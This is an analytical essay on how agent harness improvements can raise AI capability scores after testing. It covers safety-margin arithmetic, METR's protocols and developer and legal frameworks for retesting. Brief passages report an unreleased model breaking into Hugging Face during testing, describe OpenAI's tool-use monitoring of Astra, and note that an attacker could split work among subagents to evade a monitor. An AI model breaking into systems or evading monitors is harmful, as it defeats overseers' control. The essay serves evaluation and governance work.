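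Individual models can differ widely from these averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test safety in each specific configuration. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, so an independent replication would be valuable, though the overall result for map-reduce held when Gringras excluded Opus.

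These results do not bear directly on inability claims, since a model can give a biased or flattering answer without being able to build a weapon. They matter more to a developer that relies on the model behaving well. But the same problem could affect a capability test. If a new version of a coding agent passes only part of an exercise's instructions to its subagents, the score may fall even though the model is as capable as before. An evaluator should read some of the agent's logs before concluding from a different score that the model's abilities have changed.

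### Whether stronger models gain less

If the gains from a better harness shrank steadily as models improved, a developer could worry less about updates to newer products. The raw gains are hard to compare across models, because a model that already scores 70% cannot gain more than 30 points. The last column of the table therefore gives each gain as a share of the points between the original score and 100%.

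| Model and test | Simpler harness | Better harness | Gain (points) | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30% | 38% | 8 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 100% |

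The newer models closed much more of the gap than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A likely reason is that remembering a plan helps only if the plan was good. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large token budgets fits this explanation. GPT-4's result is less comparable because METR used different tasks and a harness with different weaknesses.

In the desktop experiments with *OpenGCUA*, however, weaker models tended to gain more from the harness than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did. Strong models increasingly do some of the harness's work unprompted, such as keeping a to-do list or checking their work. ARC Prize found that on ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept unusually precise notes in a shorthand it had invented, which probably helps explain its high score with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored even higher with that harness, at 81.2%, leaving less than 19 points to gain.

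Improvements in a model can replace some harness features, but no model can use information that its harness has deleted or never supplied. Stronger models may still depend on a well-chosen setup. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it highly useful when the user can set up the task to require little such judgment. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests that better prompts and task descriptions could still get considerably more out of a leading model.

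### From puzzles and coding to dangerous tasks

None of these whole-harness experiments was a test of dangerous capabilities. In METR's task set, question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight, and coding and computer administration about 36%. Cybersecurity made up 2%, from two hacking exercises in the easiest category, and AI research 1%. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for its agents, which may have exaggerated the differences between those agents.

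METR also thought that harness work might raise scores more on dangerous tasks than on its own task set. OpenAI had presumably already made the easy improvements on ordinary tasks, such as coding, when it trained GPT-4. It had less reason to train for the skills that matter in an attack, so a good harness might bring out larger improvements there. This is plausible, but METR did not test it.

The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. But playing them, like breaking into a computer network, requires an agent to explore an unfamiliar system, learn from the result of each action and remember what it learned over many steps. A harness that discards the agent's reasoning would probably also do serious damage to its performance in a simulated attack, and an evaluator who used one could badly underestimate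 the model.

The gains should transfer less well to biology when a novice only asks the model for advice. These conversations are often too short to need compaction. The novice also has to do the laboratory work, and no change to the harness can retain information the model never received, such as that a sample was contaminated or that the novice did a step badly.

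## Safety margins for improvements that come after the test

A developer that expects its product to improve can try to keep a test result valid until the next test by leaving a large enough margin below the capability threshold for any improvements in between. To set the margin, it needs to know roughly how much new tools or memory features could add to the score, but not which ones it will ship.

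### The margin rule

In the notation of the first section, *s*₀ is the measured score and *C* is the threshold. Let *g* be the gain the developer expects from harness updates each quarter, *t* the number of quarters until the next test, and *e* an allowance for error. The developer can rely on the inability claim until the next test if:

*s*₀ + *g* × *t* + *e* < *C*

In an invented example, a model scores 38 on a test with a threshold of 60. The developer expects harness updates to add 5 points a quarter, plans its next test in six months, and allows 8 points for error. The sum is 38 + 10 + 8 = 56, which supports the claim that the model will stay below the threshold until the next test.

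In the second month an update adds 9 points, which brings the observed score to 47. Four months remain until the planned test, and at the forecast rate updates will add another 6.7 points in that time. The sum is now 47 + 6.7 + 8, or about 62, so the claim lapses even though the product still scores 13 points below the threshold. The developer can no longer count on the model staying below the threshold until the test, though the model has not necessarily become dangerous.

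The claim would hold if the developer tested sooner. The current score and the error allowance add up to 55, which leaves room for three months of expected gains, so the developer could move the next test from month six to month four.

It could also work out in advance how high the score may rise before the claim lapses:

| Months since the test | Gain still expected | Score at which the claim lapses |
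|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 42 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 48.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 52 |

The table is useful only if someone measures the updated product. In the example, the developer knew the update had added 9 points, so it must have run at least a short version of the test.

The calculation also keeps the forecast for later months unchanged, which is debatable. The developer might argue that the update delivered most of the expected 10 points early, so only 1 point remains and the sum is still 56. A critic might reply that 9 points in two months shows the forecast was far too low. At that pace, the next four months would add 18 points, bringing the sum to 73. A developer that picks its method after seeing the update can easily pick one that lets it keep its claim, so it should commit to a method beforehand.

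### METR's example protocol

METR (2024) included an adjustment of this kind in an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could carry out harmful tasks on their own. The evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks, combines the results into one score, and adjusts that score for possible later improvements, such as those from "n months of elicitation effort". The evaluator compares the score with the thresholds only after making this adjustment.

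A developer cannot describe a margin if its test only returns "pass" or "fail", so METR designed a continuous score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the times quadruple with each level, up to 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get *L*. The model's time horizon in hours is then:

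*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's illustrations, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none in the last two. These rates add up to an *L* of 3.34, which corresponds to a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a better harness raised the success rate on the fifth level's day-long tasks from 10% to 60%, *L* would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double. A safety margin expressed in *L* is therefore a multiple of the measured horizon.

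METR did not settle how large the adjustment should be. It referred to its experiments with GPT-4 and offered one bound, which it called very conservative. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold. To deal with random error, METR recommended repeating the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lay below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. It said that evaluators who could not achieve this should treat the model as above the threshold.

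Evaluators can reduce the margin they need by correcting for easily fixed failures before they calculate the score. In companion guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would prevent it on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. The evaluator repairs such failures or counts the attempts as successes. "Real" failures, which have no obvious fix, still count as failures.

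The "real" category includes failures that a lot of work on better tools might fix. One of METR's examples is a long task on which the agent cannot compress everything it needs into its context. OpenAI and Anthropic have since put considerable work into compaction, which addresses this problem. A later product update may therefore remove some of the failures that an evaluator properly leaves in the score, and the safety margin has to cover them.

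If a developer's own team could not raise the score much in a month, METR considered that moderately good evidence against huge later gains. But it noted that the team might have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents could make a difficult improvement easy.

### Anthropic's policy of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which version 3 replaced in February 2026, built a margin into the company's decisions about its models. Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements included fine-tuning, better prompts and better harnesses. "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or extensive custom infrastructure.

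The policy contained rough counterparts to most parts of the margin rule. For the expected gain, staff informally forecast how far widely available techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round. For the time until the next test, Anthropic required a full assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation, or when a model's results on automated tests improved as much as they would from four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms. Anthropic used six calendar months because it had no measure of how much the improvements in elicitation added. It acknowledged in a footnote that estimating future effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

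If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty about future harnesses was therefore a reason for stronger safeguards.

The word "surprising" weakened the test. If the update in the invented example had surprised everyone, a claim about what would happen without surprises would still be correct, but it would no longer be a reason to think the model safe. Outsiders also need to see the forecast to judge whether an advance was surprising. When explaining why it left headroom, Anthropic mentioned customers who might modify the model through its fine-tuning products and thieves who might steal it, but not improvements to its own agents.

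The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. If training used the full factor of four between tests, a factor of 1.5 remained for all other improvements. A harness update equivalent to four times the training compute, like the hypothetical one in the previous section, would have exceeded that remainder. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list the missing buffer among the changes that lowered their rating of version 2.2.

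### A forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used a forecast to judge the safety margin for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months. It combined many plausible values for the current horizon and for the past rate of growth, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model in-house before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range, which was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, or about five times the measured horizon. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for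 AI systems to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to maintain themselves independently of people.

This forecast covered new models as well as better harnesses, so its safety margin was larger than updates to a fixed model would need. It also combined the expected gain and the allowance for error in a single high estimate.

METR tried the model in the Codex harness and in a simple harness with compaction, and both seemed to do worse than METR's own harness. The estimated horizon with the Codex harness was under an hour, possibly because OpenAI had designed it for a different style of work, though the tasks were also not exactly the same. When an evaluator's harness is better than the shipped product, the product's first improvements only bring it up to the level already tested, which provides some extra margin. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that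 OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

### Where margins fail

The margin rule needs a threshold in the same units as the score, but companies usually write their thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds in version 2.2 was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A developer has to choose a test score to represent such a phrase, and a bad choice can be off by more than the whole margin. METR expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold was in the right place, not whether the measurement was accurate. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift that meant.

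Testing for an earlier, measurable checkpoint can provide a safety margin. Anthropic had two thresholds for automating AI research, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It considered a model to be below both if the model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The gap between this checkpoint and the thresholds acts as a margin, but nobody has measured it.

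Tests near their ceiling cause a different problem, because the few tasks that remain unsolved may be faulty. When METR left out seven tasks it had identified as problematic, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best agent on every task would have a horizon of only about 10 hours on the full set of tasks, less than the 13 hours 25 minutes in the forecast. The test might therefore not have been able to properly measure a later model that reached the forecast.

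METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, though METR still considered the interval very wide. With a hypothetical threshold of 20 hours, the estimate could be at most 8.7 hours for the upper end to stay within the threshold, before adding any margin for better harnesses. With the old factor of 4.4, the limit would be about 4.5 hours.

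The average gain is also a poor guide if improvements come in jumps. In the invented example, suppose each quarter has a one-in-four chance of an update worth 20 points and otherwise brings no gain. The expected gain is still 5 points a quarter, so the rule still gives 56. But the chance of at least one such update within six months is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. One would raise the score to 58, or 66 with the error allowance.

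Actual gains can be larger. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. Using a high percentile instead of the average, as METR did, gives better protection. But METR estimated that percentile from past growth and warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation could break the trend.

Finally, developers may have to base their forecasts on weaker models than the one they are testing. METR's 8-point gain with GPT-4 would have been a poor predictor of GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Forecasts can also be too high, since stronger models tended to gain less from the harness in the desktop experiments. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the new model with features they have planned but not yet shipped.

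### Cautious margins and checked forecasts

A defender of margins can reply that they don't have to be accurate if their errors are mostly on the safe side. METR's one-hour bound and Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases both worked this way. The drawback is false alarms, which lead a company to delay a harmless model or add safeguards it doesn't need. To limit these effects, METR suggested that companies should often respond to an early warning with a pause and a more thorough test, not expensive protections. It also recognised that a company under pressure might design the second test to get the result it wanted.

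Very cautious bounds stop being useful as models improve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was well over an hour in November 2025, twenty months after METR proposed the bound, although METR had changed how it measured horizons by then. Once a model's horizon exceeds one hour, an evaluator has to rely on a forecast or a detailed argument about what the model could do.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they believe their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the agent's actual performance with what the evaluators projected.

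Suppose a developer forecast a gain of 5 points for each of four quarters and then measured gains of 3, 6, 2 and 14. The average is 6.25, so the forecast looks reasonable, but a 5-point margin would have been 9 points short in the last quarter. With this record, a cautious developer would allow at least 14 points for the next quarter.

Such a record takes time to build, and four quarters are too few to show how large a rare jump might be. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. Changing the test can also make forecasts harder to check. When METR revised its task set in 2026, it found that the new tasks and random noise caused most of the changes in its estimates. A score on the new set is therefore not a clean check of a forecast made with the old one.

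### How developers' frameworks scored in 2025

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. One criterion covers how a developer accounts for post-training enhancements. To meet it, the developer should specify how it includes them in capability measurements, state a safety margin for those that arrive after the evaluation, or do both. The developer should justify the margin's size with forecasts based on the speed of past improvements. It should also consider the type of model, because extra computation at the time of use can improve reasoning models more.

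The criterion accounts for only 0.75% of the overall score. It makes up 15% of a group on monitoring capabilities, and that group makes up 40% of the continuous monitoring score. The continuous monitoring score is half of one of the rating's four equally weighted parts.

The table shows the results beside two other criteria from the same group. One covers whether the developer's elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers, and the other how often the developer repeats its evaluations. The three criteria correspond roughly to the measured score, the time until the next test and the expected gain in the margin rule.

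| Developer | Elicitation | Frequency of evaluation | Post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
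| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No developer scored above 50% for post-training enhancements, and half scored zero. Anthropic earned its score by considering widely accessible enhancements when judging a model's capabilities, and Microsoft earned its score by promising to retest at least every six months to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools.

These ratings cover written commitments, so a company with good internal forecasts could still score zero. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, not its replacement.

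OpenAI had the highest score for the elicitation part of the rule but received no points for frequency, because its framework did not commit it to a regular schedule of evaluations. Without a date for the next test, an outsider cannot calculate how much improvement between tests the margin has to cover.

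## What company frameworks and laws require after an update

A company may have promised to test again when something important changes, even if it has set no date for its next test. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies commonly specify when evaluations must be run, which can include after deployment. But many of these rules refer to a new or changed model, and a harness update doesn't change the model.

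Suppose a company tests a model only as a single agent, then adds subagents to its coding agent three months after releasing the model. None of the rules described below mentions subagents, and under most of them the company would have to test again only if its own staff judged the change large enough.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report describes the protections on a deployment and how well they work. A separate Capabilities Report collects the results of dangerous-capability tests.

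OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", if the change makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable"
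- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability

Subagents could count as a significant new feature. Whether they make the Capabilities Report inapplicable depends on the harness OpenAI used in the original tests. The framework calls for testing with the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI had already tested the model with a good subagent system, the old report would still apply after it shipped a similar one three months later. If it had tested only a single agent, the report would describe a weaker configuration than the one customers now have.

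OpenAI's framework requires new capability tests only if the update also means the model could plausibly reach a new threshold. The framework has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. If a model is just below High in cybersecurity, adding subagents that can search hundreds of files at once might be enough to require new tests. If OpenAI already treats the model as High and has a Safeguards Report for that level, the same feature requires new capability tests only if the model could then plausibly reach Critical.

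Astra has already met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest one, so for that model OpenAI would have to ask whether the Safeguards Report still applied. An attacker might, for instance, divide an attack among subagents so that no single session looked harmful to a monitor.

When the framework does call for tests, OpenAI begins with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. A retest after a harness update could take fairly little work, since the automated tests might be enough if the scores stayed low.

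The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI does not need an outside body's agreement to decide that a new feature is too minor for the framework to apply.

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that harnesses improve. It treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and promises to account for this uncertainty. It also says it will watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't specify a date or an amount of improvement that would trigger a reassessment.

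A score that gives only a lower bound on a model's capability cannot show that the model is unable to do something without a safety margin. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may still recommend no further action when the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds. Any margin has to come from where OpenAI sets those thresholds or from the group's judgment, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to state how large the margin is.

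Some of the capability thresholds also depend on the tools or equipment a model can use. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model", and the one for biology covers a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment to complete the work without human intervention. A harness update could therefore move a model past either threshold even if the model itself hasn't changed.

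OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments" but does not define the term, and a new feature in a coding agent may not qualify. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the public might never learn that the group had considered subagents and decided they needed no test.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer considered the framework suitable for the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this concern to early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities and to an incident during testing in which one of OpenAI's unreleased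 models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework, two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It does not appear to have replaced its Preparedness Framework by early December, so version 2 remains the best guide to its rules on product updates.

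The measures OpenAI has announced since August mostly concern training and model release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Adding subagents to a model that customers already use involves neither step, so the update would not by itself trigger either review.

One new protection does depend on what the harness lets the model do. Constantin reports that since 7 August, OpenAI has applied new monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computation. This monitoring can cover a new feature from its first day, without anyone having to decide that the feature is significant. But it looks for bad behaviour in actual use and does not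 measure what the model could do.

### The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's legal framework

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a developer records its assessment of severe risks in a Model Report. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its reasons for accepting those risks no longer hold.

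The Code's examples of such grounds include giving a model access to more tools and increasing its inference compute, the computation it uses while working. Neither requires changing the weights. Subagents often increase the total computation spent on a task and can have their own tools. Of the rules described here, the Code most clearly treats changes outside the weights as possible reasons for a new assessment, though they must still be material.

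In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets legal requirements in the EU and California. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the new framework also covers smaller disasters. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update that was not significant under the older framework could therefore matter under the newer one.

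OpenAI gives three examples of when it might update a Model Report: the model's capabilities could change materially through further post-training, its use or integration into OpenAI's systems could materially increase risk, or a serious incident could occur. These examples don't include additional tools or inference compute, but they are only examples, and "integration" is broad enough to cover a coding agent with subagents. OpenAI would complete a risk assessment before updating the report.

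OpenAI first needs a reason to believe that the risk has changed, and it may not have one if nobody has tested the updated product. Under the framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations that could reveal such a change, for example after releasing an updated model or when it suspects that a model's risk profile has materially changed. It could use them to test its coding agent with and without subagents, but the framework does not require this after every product update.

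OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This could make the rule much more precise. For example, OpenAI might write before release that its conclusion assumes a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. If the product team later planned to ship 100 subagents with a million tokens each, the combined budget would be ten times the assumed one. Staff could see that the condition had failed without debating whether subagents were a "material" change. But the framework does not require OpenAI to make the conditions this specific or to publish them.

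### The six-month check

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if any of these exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

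In the example, the company adds subagents three months after the model's release, so the six-month check comes three months after the update. To rely on the first exception, the company has to know whether subagents have changed the model's capabilities. A short set of automated tests could provide evidence. Without new tests, the company might assume that the capabilities are the same because the weights haven't changed.

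Frequent launches can make the six-month check irrelevant before it is due. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A six-month check on the September model would fall in March 2027, when it may no longer be among OpenAI's most capable models. Customers might still use it, and its harness could still improve. OpenAI would still have a general duty to update the report, but no fixed date for reviewing the model.

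The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer compare a model with one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. Suppose the developer has tested a stronger new model with subagents and found the risk acceptable. It might then argue that its older model is no more dangerous in the same harness, and avoid a full assessment of that combination. This argument would be reasonable if the older model scored lower on every relevant test and had equally good safeguards, but much less convincing if the new model's risk were acceptable only because of protections the old one lacked.

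OpenAI promises to update Model Reports only for models subject to the EU AI Act. If it offers the same model and product elsewhere, an assessment done for the EU would also provide some evidence about the risk to people outside it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

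Subagents do not modify the trained model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that adding them does not require a new transparency report. It could also define modification more widely to include major changes to tools or inference compute. The Act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a clear promise to retest after such changes would have legal force in California.

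OpenAI's framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI uses the same type of document as its Model Report in the EU and its transparency report in California. But its detailed commitment to update the document after a material change applies only to models covered by the EU Act, and the framework doesn't separately define a substantial modification. If OpenAI revised a Model Report because of subagents, it would be following that commitment rather than a clear California rule about subagents.

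### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and amended it four times by July. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains version 2.2's requirement for a full assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model that Anthropic still deploys on a chosen "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

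For each model, the report must include evidence about dangerous capabilities, describe the protections in place and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic can analyse similar models together. The policy does not require new capability tests for every report, or tests in the latest version of the product. Anthropic could therefore reuse an old model's pre-release results after Claude Code had gained new features, as long as it considered the results relevant.

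A new feature can also ship just after a report's coverage date. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 August with a coverage date of 2 July, and adds subagents to Claude Code on 3 July. If the next report comes out six months later, on 1 February, it will appear almost seven months after the update. At about six versions a week, Claude Code would have had some 180 versions by then. If Anthropic had shipped the feature one day earlier, the August report would have had to cover the model as deployed with it.

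Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. Adding subagents to a model's harness without changing its weights does not make it a new release. Even if Anthropic chose to treat the combination as new, it would have to be significantly more capable than the most capable model Anthropic has analysed, not just better than it was before. An older model such as Opus 4.8 would be unlikely to meet that threshold after the release of Opus 5.

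For models in internal use, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. "Misalignment" here means that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. This rule could more easily apply to harness changes, because Anthropic could make the determination after it first deployed the model. If a new system of subagents let staff hand over far more research to a model, Anthropic might decide that the risk had increased. The policy does not make clear whether this would require a new analysis if Anthropic had already analysed the same model in a weaker harness.

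How Anthropic uses a model can also bring it into the next Risk Report. The policy always includes internal models that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Better subagents and memory could help a model reach that level of autonomy without further training.

Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. For example, if a report had relied on users approving every command, this rule would cover a later decision to approve most commands automatically. It would cover adding subagents only if they weakened a safeguard the report described.

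The policy's recommendations for the whole industry refer to products more directly. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a strong argument that its "product surfaces" will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An upgraded coding agent is one such surface. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet this standard, but it expects to do so continuously, which would require the argument to hold after each update. The recommendation does not specify when Anthropic should test whether the argument still holds.

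### Who reviews Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees must see the full text. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by saying that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

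Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report leaves out information an outside researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". The Trust can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not test whether Anthropic's judgments about risk are correct.

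Anthropic's voluntary policy has no harness trigger, but the company addresses its legal obligations in separate documents, so the policy alone does not establish what Anthropic must do under the EU Code or California law.

Anthropic's earlier experience helps explain why it moved away from frequent tests. The first version of its policy required an assessment every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter schedule had led staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough tests and better methods. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several attempts. It considered the resulting risk small.

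### Comparing the rules

The table compares the four sets of rules and applies them to the example of subagents.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | New and updated deployments, including agents | Frontier models | Anthropic's models and decisions | Frontier models |
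| Trigger | A significant change that makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable | Grounds to believe that the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold | A significantly more capable model | A new or substantially modified model |
| Schedule | None | A check every six months, with three exceptions | A Risk Report every three to six months | None for transparency reports |
| Who judges | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | OpenAI, with oversight by its Irish company's board in the EU | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer, under its published criteria |
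| What the company publishes | Results for major deployments | Details when a model launches | Risk Reports with redactions, and analyses between them | A transparency report |
| Subagents with the same weights | New tests if an unaddressed threshold is plausibly within reach | New assessment if they materially increase risk | Usually nothing before the next Risk Report | Probably no new report |

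In the previous section's invented example, an update raised a model's score from 38 to 47, still below the threshold of 60, but the inability claim lapsed. If that update added subagents, OpenAI would have a strong reason to apply the Preparedness Framework, because reaching the threshold had become plausible. It would also need a new risk assessment under the Frontier Governance Framework if it had accepted the risk because of the original margin below the threshold. Anthropic's policy would not require an immediate analysis, because the score of 47 did not come from a new model. SB 53 would probably not require one either.

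If the company had not measured the gain, the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge from a description of the feature and could easily think the safety margin was still 22 points.

### What companies have published in practice

OpenAI has published safety evaluations of particular agents. Its Preparedness Framework cites the system card for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, for examples of dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI later published a similar card for ChatGPT agent. Both cards accompanied product launches, which give a company a clear occasion to test. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI does when it adds a feature to an existing agent.

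The closest case among OpenAI's documents is the appendix on the "dots" agents, which OpenAI added to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation 26 days after the model's release. OpenAI therefore documented a different way of using the same model without waiting six months or for the next model. But "dots" was a new product, and an appendix can describe new safeguards without showing that the company repeated its capability tests.

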